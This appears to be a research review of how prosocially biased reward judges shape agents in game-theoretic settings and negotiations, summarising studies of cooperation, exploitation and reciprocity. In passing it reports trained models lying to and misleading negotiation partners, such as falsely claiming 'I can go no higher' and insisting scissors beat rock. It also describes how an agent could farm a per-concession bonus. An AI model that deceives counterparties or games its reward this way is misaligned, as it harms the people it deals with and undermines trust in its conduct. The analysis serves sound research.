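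For other payoffs, write T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation becomes the better choice

- against a defector when a > (P − S)/(T − P)
- against a cooperator when a > (T − R)/(R − S).

The order of the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, they are 1 and 1/3, so an agent with a = 1/2 would learn conditional cooperation. The same judge could therefore make an agent exploitable in one prisoner's dilemma and lead it to reciprocate sensibly in another.

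The thresholds coincide in the donation game, where a player can give up c to provide the other with a benefit b. T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c, so both formulas reduce to c/b. An agent helps everyone if a is above c/b and no one if a is below it. When b is five times c, as in the simulations by Pires and colleagues, a weight just over 1/5 is enough. Biologists use the same construction to explain altruism among relatives. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* adds the other player's payoff in proportion to genetic relatedness.

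A larger group can lower the threshold a good deal. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff before the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. In an n-player prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player c and brings b to each of the others, that fraction is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which corresponds to a weight a of c/(b(n − 1)). If c is 1 and b is 5, the agent needs a weight above 0.2 in a pair but only 0.02 in a group of eleven. A bias too weak to show up in a two-player test could therefore change behaviour in a large group, as long as the judge adds up everyone's gains. If it averages them, the threshold stays at c/b.

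A threshold of this kind also appeared in longer games that agents had to learn by trial and error. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents that kept part of their reward and shared out the rest, and increased the shared part in steps. In one seven-agent game, the group's total reward was 295 when each agent gave every other agent's reward a third as much weight as its own. The total was 540 at two fifths, and larger weights brought no further gain. The jump may overstate the weight's effect, because each step continued the training from the previous one and the experiment had only five repetitions. But a designer who tested a few mild biases and found them harmless could easily miss such a jump at a slightly stronger bias.

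### Games with a winner and a loser

In a zero-sum game, if the agent's payoff is x, the other player's payoff y is −x, so a reward of x + ay equals (1 − a)x. As long as the weight a is below 1, this is the original reward on a smaller scale, and the best way to play does not change. A judge that gave the opponent's result half the weight of the agent's own would train a chess program towards the same moves as an unbiased one. At a = 1 every game scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn from, and above 1 the agent is rewarded for losing.

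A smaller reward can still slow training, because the judge's scores contain random errors that don't shrink as a rises. Multiplying the scores back up would multiply the errors too. To tell a good move from a slightly worse one, the agent has to play enough games for the errors to average out. The number of games it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a)², so it needs four times as many at a = 1/2 as at a = 0, and a hundred times as many at a = 0.9.

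Haggling over a fixed sum is more vulnerable to a cooperative reward than a zero-sum game is, because the two sides may fail to reach a deal. Suppose an agent demands a share of 100 points, and the chance that the other side accepts falls steadily from certainty, if the agent demands nothing, to zero, if it demands everything. A selfish agent does best by demanding 50, which earns it 25 points on average. A judge with a weak bias of a = 0.2 adds a fifth of the other side's share whenever there is a deal, so the agent loses more reward when a negotiation fails than a selfish agent would. Its best demand falls to 37.5 and its average earnings to about 23. With a moderate bias of a = 1/2, its best demand is zero and it earns nothing, because a certain deal that gives the other side everything scores 50, which is more than any higher demand would score on average.

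### Dislike of inequality

A judge may care about the gap between the players more than about the other player's gain. The standard model of this preference comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who used it to explain why people share money evenly in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. For two players, it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

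The weight α measures the dislike of being behind, and β the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1. A player who is ahead and has β = 1/2 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. With β = 1, they would throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

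In a contest where a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the winner finishes 2 points ahead of the loser. If the agent is penalized β for each point of its lead, a win is worth 1 − 2β. This is negative when β exceeds 1/2, so the agent prefers a draw and would let a losing opponent recover.

Even below that point, the agent plays too cautiously. With α and β both at 0.4, a win is worth 0.2 and a loss −1.8, so the agent should choose a risky line of play that ends in a win or a loss over a certain draw only if the risky line wins more than 90% of the time. For a selfish agent the threshold is 50%, and concern for the other player's payoff doesn't change it, because that concern shrinks wins and losses equally. If the contest has no draws, the agent still tries to win for any β below 1.

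Fehr and Schmidt assigned β = 0.6 to 40% of people to match the offers made in ultimatum games. Taken literally, the model implies that these people would rather draw at chess than win. Many people who would split money evenly still play chess to win, and the model was not meant to cover chess. Fehr and Schmidt treated an equal split as fair because their subjects arrived as equals and received their roles by chance. A judge makes a mistake if it applies this standard for dividing a windfall to a contest.

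In the prisoner's dilemma, the same preference gives the agent some protection. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects however much it dislikes inequality. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − 5β, so the agent cooperates if β is above 2/5. If it must act before knowing its partner's choice, an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6 should cooperate only if it thinks the partner is at least 86% likely to cooperate. As Fehr and Schmidt point out for games of this type, when only one player cares enough about inequality, both end up defecting.

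An agent that dislikes being behind can also turn down money. Fehr and Schmidt show that a responder in the ultimatum game refuses any share smaller than α/(1 + 2α), where α is the strength of that dislike. When α is 1, this threshold is a third of the total.

Market competition can stop inequality aversion from affecting behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which several proposers compete to make the one offer that a responder accepts. At least two of them offer everything, however much they dislike inequality, because no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome and each would rather someone else came off worse. Inequality aversion still matters in markets where a competitor can destroy the gains from a deal it considers unfair. An inequality-averse judge could therefore do little harm in an auction but a lot in a two-player contest.

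Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five small neural networks on a version of this reward. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply. Agents that disliked being ahead learned to cooperate, and two of the five regularly did the cleaning. An agent can quickly shrink its lead by cleaning because the others then have more apples to eat, but free riders eat those apples too. The method worked only when a large proportion of the group disliked being ahead, and Hughes and colleagues call these agents "quite exploitable". The formula protects agents in a two-player dilemma, but it did not protect them in this larger one.

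In another game, Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Disliking being ahead helped only slightly. A single agent that disliked being behind could keep the others from overharvesting by fining them. Each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50. The group preserved its apples but lost much of its reward to the fines.

### Approval of acts labelled cooperative

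A judge may also add a fixed bonus, L, for any act described as cooperative in the transcript, regardless of the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector then earns L, while defecting earns 1. Cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 + L, while defecting earns 5. If L is between 1 and 2, the agent cooperates only with defectors, the same perverse policy as before. If L is above 2, it cooperates with everyone.

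The result improves if the judge also approves of defecting against a known defector. Defecting against such a partner now earns 1 + L and cooperating still earns L, so the agent defects. It still cooperates with cooperators once L is above 2. The agent has learned conditional cooperation, and players it knows to be defectors can't exploit it, however large the bonus.

Most of the models that Pires and colleagues tested fall between these two kinds of judge. If a judge approves of helping a bad partner more often than of refusing, by a margin d, cooperating with a defector earns an average bonus dL larger than defecting does. The agent starts to cooperate with defectors when L exceeds 1/d. Based on the published approval rates, this threshold is about 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.2 for GPT-4o. With L at 2.5, and assuming clear verdicts on how to treat good partners, an agent trained on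 GPT-4o's approval would learn to reciprocate, while one trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku's would learn to cooperate with everyone.

Designers can get reciprocity without a biased reward. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) kept the reward unchanged and modified the learning rule to account for how the opponent would respond. Their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

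A bonus for labels has two further effects that the payoff-based biases lack. It can change play in a zero-sum game, since an agent will give up a win worth 1 for a draw if offering the draw earns a bonus above 1. An agent can also collect the bonus repeatedly. A negotiator that earns L for every concession has a reason to open with an absurd demand and retreat in many small steps, which would look accommodating in a transcript but might annoy the other parties. A bonus is guaranteed not to change which policy is best only if it follows a formula called potential-based shaping, and a bonus for each friendly-sounding act does not.

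### Stag hunts, where the bias can help

In the stag hunt, concern for the other player can raise the agent's own payoff. With the earlier payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone, a selfish agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to join. Two agents that start out doubtful both hunt hares, see each other do so and become more doubtful. They settle on the worse equilibrium even though neither gains from it.

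Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that concern for the partner makes this outcome less likely. With the payoff letters used above and their weights rewritten in terms of a, the agent hunts the stag if it puts the chance that its partner will do so above

p* = [(P − S) − a(T − P)] / [(1 + a)(R + P − S − T)].

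In the example, R is 4, S is 0, and T and P are both 3, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. The formula becomes 3/(4(1 + a)). A selfish agent therefore hunts stag only if its partner is more than 75% likely to join. With a = 1 the threshold falls to 37.5%, so the agent will sometimes hunt stag even when its partner probably won't. If the partner is also learning, seeing more stag hunting makes it more willing to join. Mutual stag hunting remains an equilibrium at every value of a, because it gives both players their highest payoff.

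The proof also covers pairs in which only one player has the bias, which matters because a principal usually controls only one agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with simple learners in a game where hunting together gave a reward of 2, foraging gave 1, and the penalty for hunting alone varied. One prosocial agent was almost as effective as two, although neither guaranteed success. A principal who cared only about their own agent's reward could still do better with a prosocial agent than with a selfish one.

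With more players, one agent's influence depended on its position. When four agents were each connected only to a fifth at the center, the group was much more likely to reach the good outcome if the central agent was prosocial. When every agent played every other, a single prosocial agent made little difference. In another game, where everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort among the five, the agents coordinated poorly even when all were prosocial and the reward for success was high.

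Peysakhovich and Lerer then studied games where agents move around a grid and see only the pixels. In one, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point, or wait for it to mature and give both players 2 points. One prosocial agent helped, because once it waited, the other easily learned that waiting earned more. In another, a stag chased whichever agent was closer. Agents that were still exploring tended to meet it alone, suffer the penalty and learn to keep away, so one prosocial agent made little difference and two were needed. The equations don't account for how likely untrained agents are to reach the good outcome by chance, but in these games that likelihood mattered as much as the payoffs.

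These were small networks trained in 2017. The benefit also depends on the partner adapting. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a selfish agent does better if the partner will never learn to hunt the stag, and that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent if any part of the game is a social dilemma. They also advise against weights above the equivalent of a = 1. Up to that weight, the agent sacrifices its own payoff only when the combined payoff rises.

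### Which bias distorts which game

The other two biases also change how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt the stag before it is worth joining in. Dislike of being ahead lowers this threshold from 75% to about 52% when β is 0.6, because an agent that catches a hare while its partner fails ends up ahead. Dislike of being behind raises it from 75% to 86% when α is 1. A bonus L for hunting the stag lowers it to (3 − L)/4, or 50% when L is 1, but with a bonus above 3 the agent would hunt the stag even if it was certain to be alone.

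| Bias | Prisoner's dilemma | Contest with draws | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other's payoff (a) | exploitable above 1/4 | no change in best play below 1 | helps |
| Dislike of inequality (α, β) | defects against defectors | too cautious, then prefers draws when β is above 1/2 | β helps, α hurts |
| Bonus for cooperative labels (L) | exploitable above 1 | may give up a win if L is above 1 | helps, unless the partner never joins |

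No form of prosocial bias is safest in every game. Concern for the other player's payoff leaves competitive play intact but exposes the agent to exploitation in social dilemmas, while dislike of inequality does roughly the reverse, at least with two players. To predict the damage, a designer has to know both the form and the strength of the judge's bias.

Watching a model choose cooperative moves won't settle that. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, gave four models the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma with the actions labelled only A and B. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, tended to choose the action that could lead to the largest joint payoff. Herr and colleagues attribute this to the models focusing on the largest gains rather than to a cooperative disposition. A judge with the same habit might reward an agent for hunting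 stag without considering whether its partner was likely to join.

Changing the scale of the payoffs would help distinguish some of these possibilities. If every payoff doubles, the thresholds for a, α and β stay the same, but L must double to have the same effect. If a judge's verdicts shift when the stakes change from tens of points to thousands, it is probably responding more to labels, or to the size of the numbers, than to the balance between the players.

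### Binary, noisy and end-of-episode scores

The calculations so far assume that the judge returns a precise number after every round. Many judges answer only yes or no, as GPT-3 did for Kwon and colleagues, and the agent then maximises its chance of a yes. Suppose the judge approves of any result in the prisoner's dilemma where x + ay is at least 4. At a = 0.4, it approves whenever the partner cooperates and disapproves whenever the partner defects, whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing about how to act. A precise score with the same bias would have taught it to cooperate with defectors. At a = 0.9, the agent wins approval against a defector only if it cooperates.

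With a pass mark, the bias can also affect zero-sum games, which are otherwise immune to it. If a win is worth 1 − a, where a is the bias, and the judge requires at least 0.5, no result passes when a is above 0.5. In a negotiation, an agent whose deals already pass has no reason to press for better ones.

If a judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, the difference between the average rewards for two actions shrinks by a fifth, but the better action still earns more. Mistakes that favor one action can make the worse action earn more. If a tough strategy succeeds 50% of the time and a generous one 40%, and the judge wrongly passes a fifth of the generous failures, the generous strategy earns approval 52% of the time and the agent learns it. This judge would agree with an accurate human on every tough episode and 88% of the generous ones, about as good as the agreement rates developers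 report.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that if an agent has little influence on other players' payoffs, including them in its reward makes that reward more variable and slows learning. With a summed reward, an agent may also score highly because of what its teammates did. Willis and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both mention that this can produce "lazy" agents, so a strongly cooperative reward can lead to poor teammates even when everyone's interests coincide.

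The timing of the reward also matters. A judge that reads a whole transcript gives its score only at the end, so the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the fairness part of the reward, its benefits disappeared. They conclude that it had worked as an early warning, penalising greed immediately when the damage would come much later. An end-of-episode judge could have the same preference for fairness and still fail to teach it to the agent.

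Scoring a game at the end instead of after each round can also change what counts as fair. If two players take turns exploiting each other, one round ends 5–0 and the next 0–5. A judge averse to inequality would penalise both rounds if it scored them separately, but not if it scored the totals, which are equal at 5–5. A reward for the other player's payoff adds up to the same amount either way.

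## How cooperative agents lose to selfish ones, and how reciprocity can protect them

How much a cooperative bias harms an agent depends on its opponent. Two agents that lean towards cooperation do well together in a prisoner's dilemma, but either can lose every round to an opponent without that bias. In some games, an agent starts losing when it gives even a small weight to the other side's payoff.

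People who call the bias a distortion base their case on this. The principal never agreed to give anything away and did not choose who would receive it. A generous agent concedes most to whoever pushes hardest, so over many dealings its concessions go mainly to the least considerate parties. A car seller who wanted to help poorer buyers would not do it by giving the biggest discounts to the pushiest ones. The losses can also grow, because an opponent that deals with the same agent thousands of times can train against it and learn which appeals work.

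The best reply is that unconditional cooperation does hurt an agent's principal, but a selfish reward doesn't solve the problem. If every agent learns only from its own payoff, they may all end up defecting, which leaves every principal worse off. Principals would then do best with agents that have learned conditional cooperation. Critics of the bias can agree, and add that a fixed leaning towards generosity doesn't teach an agent when to stop cooperating. Experiments with trained language models support parts of both arguments, though none of the experiments below used a biased judge.

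### Greedy training and its victims

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* compares several ways of training agents on the same three games. Each game has two players and ten rounds, and the researchers computed all rewards from the payoffs.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the actions renamed A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. They claim items at the same time, and if the claims to an item exceed the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to their claim. The total payoff is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more, but in a single round a player always does best by claiming everything.

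The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, claim coins and then see each other's hands. If they always leave the coins to the player with the winning hand, that player gets 100 points each round, and over time each player averages 50. If both claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

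The researchers first trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own payoff. In all three games, every model ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out more cooperative but lost this during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. So a model's initial cooperative leaning may not survive training if the reward is selfish. Training would keep reinforcing a leaning built into the reward itself, so that leaning would not fade.

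Greedy training also produced agents that could beat much larger models. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to come out ahead, and its lead kept growing. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this and claimed less. GPT-5 Nano fell for the same trick in one training run. The researchers describe GPT-OSS-120B as too cooperative, but believing that scissors beat rock is a failure of attention, and a model with no concern for its opponent could make the same mistake.

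Agents trained on a summed reward served as a cooperative comparison. With each other, they averaged 49.9 points a round in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. A cooperator that claimed every coin whenever it held the winning hand would have averaged 25, so the cooperative agents seem to have given up coins even when they valued them more. The greedy agents could have averaged 49.9 by cooperating with the same partners, so they gained only 0.7 points a round from being greedy, while each partner lost 32.4.

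### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

The researchers then turned to Advantage Alignment, the method by Duque and colleagues that leaves the reward alone and changes the learning rule. An action's advantage is the difference between the return that followed it and the average return over repeated plays of the same game. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for the opponent's. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

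A₁(t) + wγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where w sets the strength of the added term and γ gives less weight to rounds further back. The bracket is positive if the agent has done well lately and negative if it has done badly. The added term therefore favours actions that help the opponent after good rounds and actions that hurt the opponent after bad ones.

Suppose w and γ are both 1, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the opponent. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + 2 = +1, and training makes this generous action more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages the action more strongly than the agent's own advantage of −1 would. Opponents that treat the agent well then earn more than those that don't, so an opponent that is also learning has a reason to cooperate.

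The weight w needs tuning. If it is too small, agents still learn to act selfishly. If it is too large, an agent can increase the added term by lowering its own payoff, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

The researchers trained eight copies of a Qwen model this way for each game. In the table, these models are the reciprocators, and each row lists average payoffs per round in the same order as the players. The cooperators and greedy agents are simple programs in Split No-Comm and trained models in Trust-and-Split.

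| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Reciprocator and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Reciprocator and reciprocator | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Reciprocator and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the reciprocators cooperated with each other almost all the time and lost only the first round to a defector.

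With these payoffs, a reciprocator can earn more than a greedy agent even when few of its opponents reciprocate. In Trust-and-Split, it earns 1.3 points a round less than a greedy agent would against greedy opponents, but 11.6 more against other reciprocators. If all its opponents are of these two kinds, it earns more overall once about one in ten is a reciprocator. In Split No-Comm, about one in fifty is enough. An unconditional cooperator, by contrast, earns less than a greedy agent whether its opponents are greedy or cooperative.

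The averages include two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs that ended in greedy play, so the six that worked must have averaged about 46 of a possible 50 points with each other. The two failed runs may also explain some of the reciprocators' apparent exploitation of cooperators.

In a harder test, the researchers trained new agents to earn as much as they could against a fixed reciprocator. These agents found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, perhaps because defection is harder to recognise there.

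Advantage Alignment's main limit is that it needs the other agent's advantages during training, though not afterward. A designer who trains a model against copies of itself has these, because the designer sets both players' payoffs. In a real car sale the buyer's values are private, so the designer would have to train against simulated buyers and hope that they resemble real ones. Training also requires information about how each round went for each player, which a judge that gives one verdict on a whole transcript doesn't provide.

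Advantage Alignment had earlier worked with small neural networks, but its results with language models are limited to Qwen 2.5 in two-player games. All three runs with Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, broke down under the same settings.

### Do untrained models bargain badly out of generosity?

A single price negotiation has no later game in which to return a favour, so a selfish reward can pay off well. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy everyday products from a seller played by another copy of the model. The buyer had a private budget and the seller a private cost. When the budget exceeded the cost, the reward for a deal was

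(budget − price) / (budget − cost),

so paying the whole budget earned 0 and buying at cost earned 1. Failing to agree also earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock. It then raised them, and later became aggressive again while still closing about 90% of deals. In one example, it had $56 to spend. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. After training, it opened at $10 and paid $30, after falsely telling the seller "I can go no higher". A principal who wanted an honest agent would have had to include honesty in the reward.

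The researchers also tested buyers against sellers told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to yield. The table shows average rewards.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| Untrained 30B model | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |

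The researchers attribute the general-purpose models' weak results against begging sellers to "artificial empathy", but their figures don't fit that explanation well. GPT-5.4 earned almost as much from a begging seller as from a neutral one, and much less from an insulting one. Begging also reduced the trained buyer's earnings more than GPT-5.4's. The comparison is imperfect because a seller told to beg or insult may also have held out for a different price.

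The results with GPT-5.4 in both roles are more informative. It earned only 0.182 as a buyer, so it kept most of the gains as a seller. If it had conceded as a buyer out of generosity, it should have been generous as a seller too. The untrained 30B model offered more than its own budget in about 10% of negotiations, which looks more like a mistake than generosity.

Tabacof and Joglekar provide another way to tell generosity from lack of skill. Their sellers negotiated contracts with at least seven terms, so a seller could gain by taking value from the buyer or by finding trades that suited both. Generosity can't explain why an agent misses trades that suit both, since an agent that cared about the buyer would want them. At the first learning rate they used, which sets how much each training step changes the model, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter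 model and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter model. At three times that rate, the buyer's loss was only 55% and 48% of the gain, and the two sides' combined payoff rose. Lack of skill therefore explains at least part of the untrained sellers' weakness. Either cause could explain why they left the buyer value that the trained sellers took.

A small model's failure to improve can also come from its training settings. At the first learning rate, the model with 2.3 billion parameters gained almost nothing. At three times that rate, the model with 4.5 billion parameters improved the most, by 0.089. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so these differences are uncertain.

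Polite language was a poor guide to concessions. At ten times the original rate, the smallest model took more from buyers than any other version, yet it began 53% of its turns with "I appreciate". A judge that responded to tone might have mistaken it for a generous seller.

Results from a real market also suggest that an agent's skill matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, sellers got $2.68 more on average when the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented them instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, although with so few people a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Participants rated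 deals by the two models as equally fair, which supports the critics' worry that principals won't notice what a weak agent costs them.

Researchers could test this more directly by showing a model several finished deals and asking which it would sign for its principal. A generous model would pick one that left money for the other side, while an unskilled one would pick the best deal for its principal but fail to negotiate it. Researchers could also have the model bargain with a program that has no owner, so nobody gains from its concessions. Concessions made out of generosity should then disappear, while those caused by a lack of skill should remain. The difference matters to designers because removing a judge's bias won't fix a lack of skill. Affonso's finding that bargaining demands were unrelated to cooperation rates is another reason not to treat soft bargaining as proof of a prosocial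 bias.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model's instructions, quoted in Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In the first, month-long phase, it still sold goods below cost and gave discounts, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

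For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Losing weeks became rare, and Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes. They mainly supply information and discipline, which suggests that some of the earlier losses came from poor bookkeeping rather than kindness.

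The company also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A designer who uses one copy of a model to judge another could have the same problem.

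Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models, tools and instructions changed together and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* still found ways to get free goods when Anthropic handed the shop over to them.

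### Larger groups, and losses without an exploiter

Reciprocity works best when an agent can tell who cheated it, but in many groups it can't. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of 4 to 256 players in which each player knows only how many others cooperated in the last round. In these groups, a player that stops cooperating in response to defectors also hurts the cooperators.

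Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for games of 20 rounds and turned them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one. In one game, the players' contributions are doubled and divided equally among everyone, so a player in a group of 64 who contributes 1 point gets back only about 0.03 points. With strategies from Claude and GPT, the total payoff collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%.

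Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. When the users played in groups of 64, selfish strategies grew to between 81% and 91% of the population, depending on the game, and the total payoff was only 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, collective strategies kept between 18% and 56% of the population, and the total payoff was 57% to 91% of the way to the best result. Gemini's collective strategies, which cooperated less readily than those of the other two models, survived best in two of the three games with groups of four. The exact figures depend on how strongly users respond to differences in payoff, and real users may have other reasons for choosing an agent.

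A group with no selfish members can also lose points by cooperating too much. In another of their games, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half of them contribute. The group does best when exactly half contribute, for an average of 2.5 points. If everyone contributes, the average falls to 2, a fifth less, because half of the contributions were unnecessary. Groups with mostly collective strategies did contribute too much.

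Restraint hurt agents more in a simulated fishery. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language models decided how much effort to put into fishing a shared lake. Every agent had to eat a fixed amount each round and starved if its supplies ran out. Nobody told the agents how their catches would affect the lake. Some groups began with altruistic norms, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with selfish ones.

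Where fish bred quickly, altruistic groups of the smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved, and selfish groups often lasted longer. Reciprocity could not have saved the altruists, because there was no defector to respond to. Where fish bred slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, lasted longer than selfish ones. Gupta and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and in the fast-breeding lake, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival while the mix of starting norms explained 2%. Still, a judge that rewarded small catches regardless of how fast the fish bred would have protected the agents in the slow-breeding lake but helped to starve them in the fast-breeding one.

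## Why cooperative agents can make a multi-agent system safer

When many agents share a market or a resource, losses to people other than an agent's principal also matter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, lets its user choose later and cancels the rest. The user gets what they wanted, but if most people's assistants did this, restaurants would turn customers away and then sit half empty.

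The harm comes from a conflict between users' interests, so making each assistant more obedient to its user doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that gave some weight to the interests of restaurants and other diners would book only one table. This is the main argument for treating prosocial bias as a safety asset. The argument depends on whether rules, such as a charge for cancelling, could prevent the same harm, and on whether considerate agents can last among selfish ones.

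### The cooperative-AI programme

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperation as a research field of its own. It argued that most AI research had tried to make individual systems more intelligent, and that too little had studied how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and some different coauthors repeated the case in *Cooperative AI* (2021), a commentary in *Nature*. It described self-driving cars as mastering their physical surroundings while remaining novices at coordinating with other road users.

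Driving also illustrates the four abilities that Dafoe and colleagues want machines to have. A car needs to understand what other drivers intend, and to communicate with them, for example to warn the cars behind it about debris. It needs to make credible commitments, because another driver may let it into a lane only if it will keep moving across to the next one. Drivers as a group also need institutions, such as congestion charges.

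These are capabilities, the things a system can do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes them from propensities, the things a system tends to do. For example, a driver may have the capability to read another driver's intentions and the propensity to let the other driver in. A judge's prosocial bias mainly affects propensities, because it rewards an agent for conceding or sharing more often.

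The abilities and dispositions that help agents cooperate can also cause harm. Knowing what someone needs helps a negotiator find a good deal, but it also helps an extortionist choose a threat. An agent that can make credible promises may be able to make credible threats too. A propensity to punish can deter cheating or prolong a feud. Better cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders, as in collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists altruism, spite and exploitability among the relevant traits, without claiming that any of them is always desirable.

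Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, just as giving every chess player lessons leaves the balance between them unchanged. They add that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than smaller rival ones. They present this as a hypothesis, and it offers only limited support for using a biased judge, because it concerns abilities that everyone gains, whereas one developer's judge would change the inclinations of that developer's agents alone.

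The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent that anyone could exploit. It wants agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present. Most of the judges that Pires and colleagues tested would fail to train such agents, because those judges gave more approval to helping a bad partner than to refusing to help.

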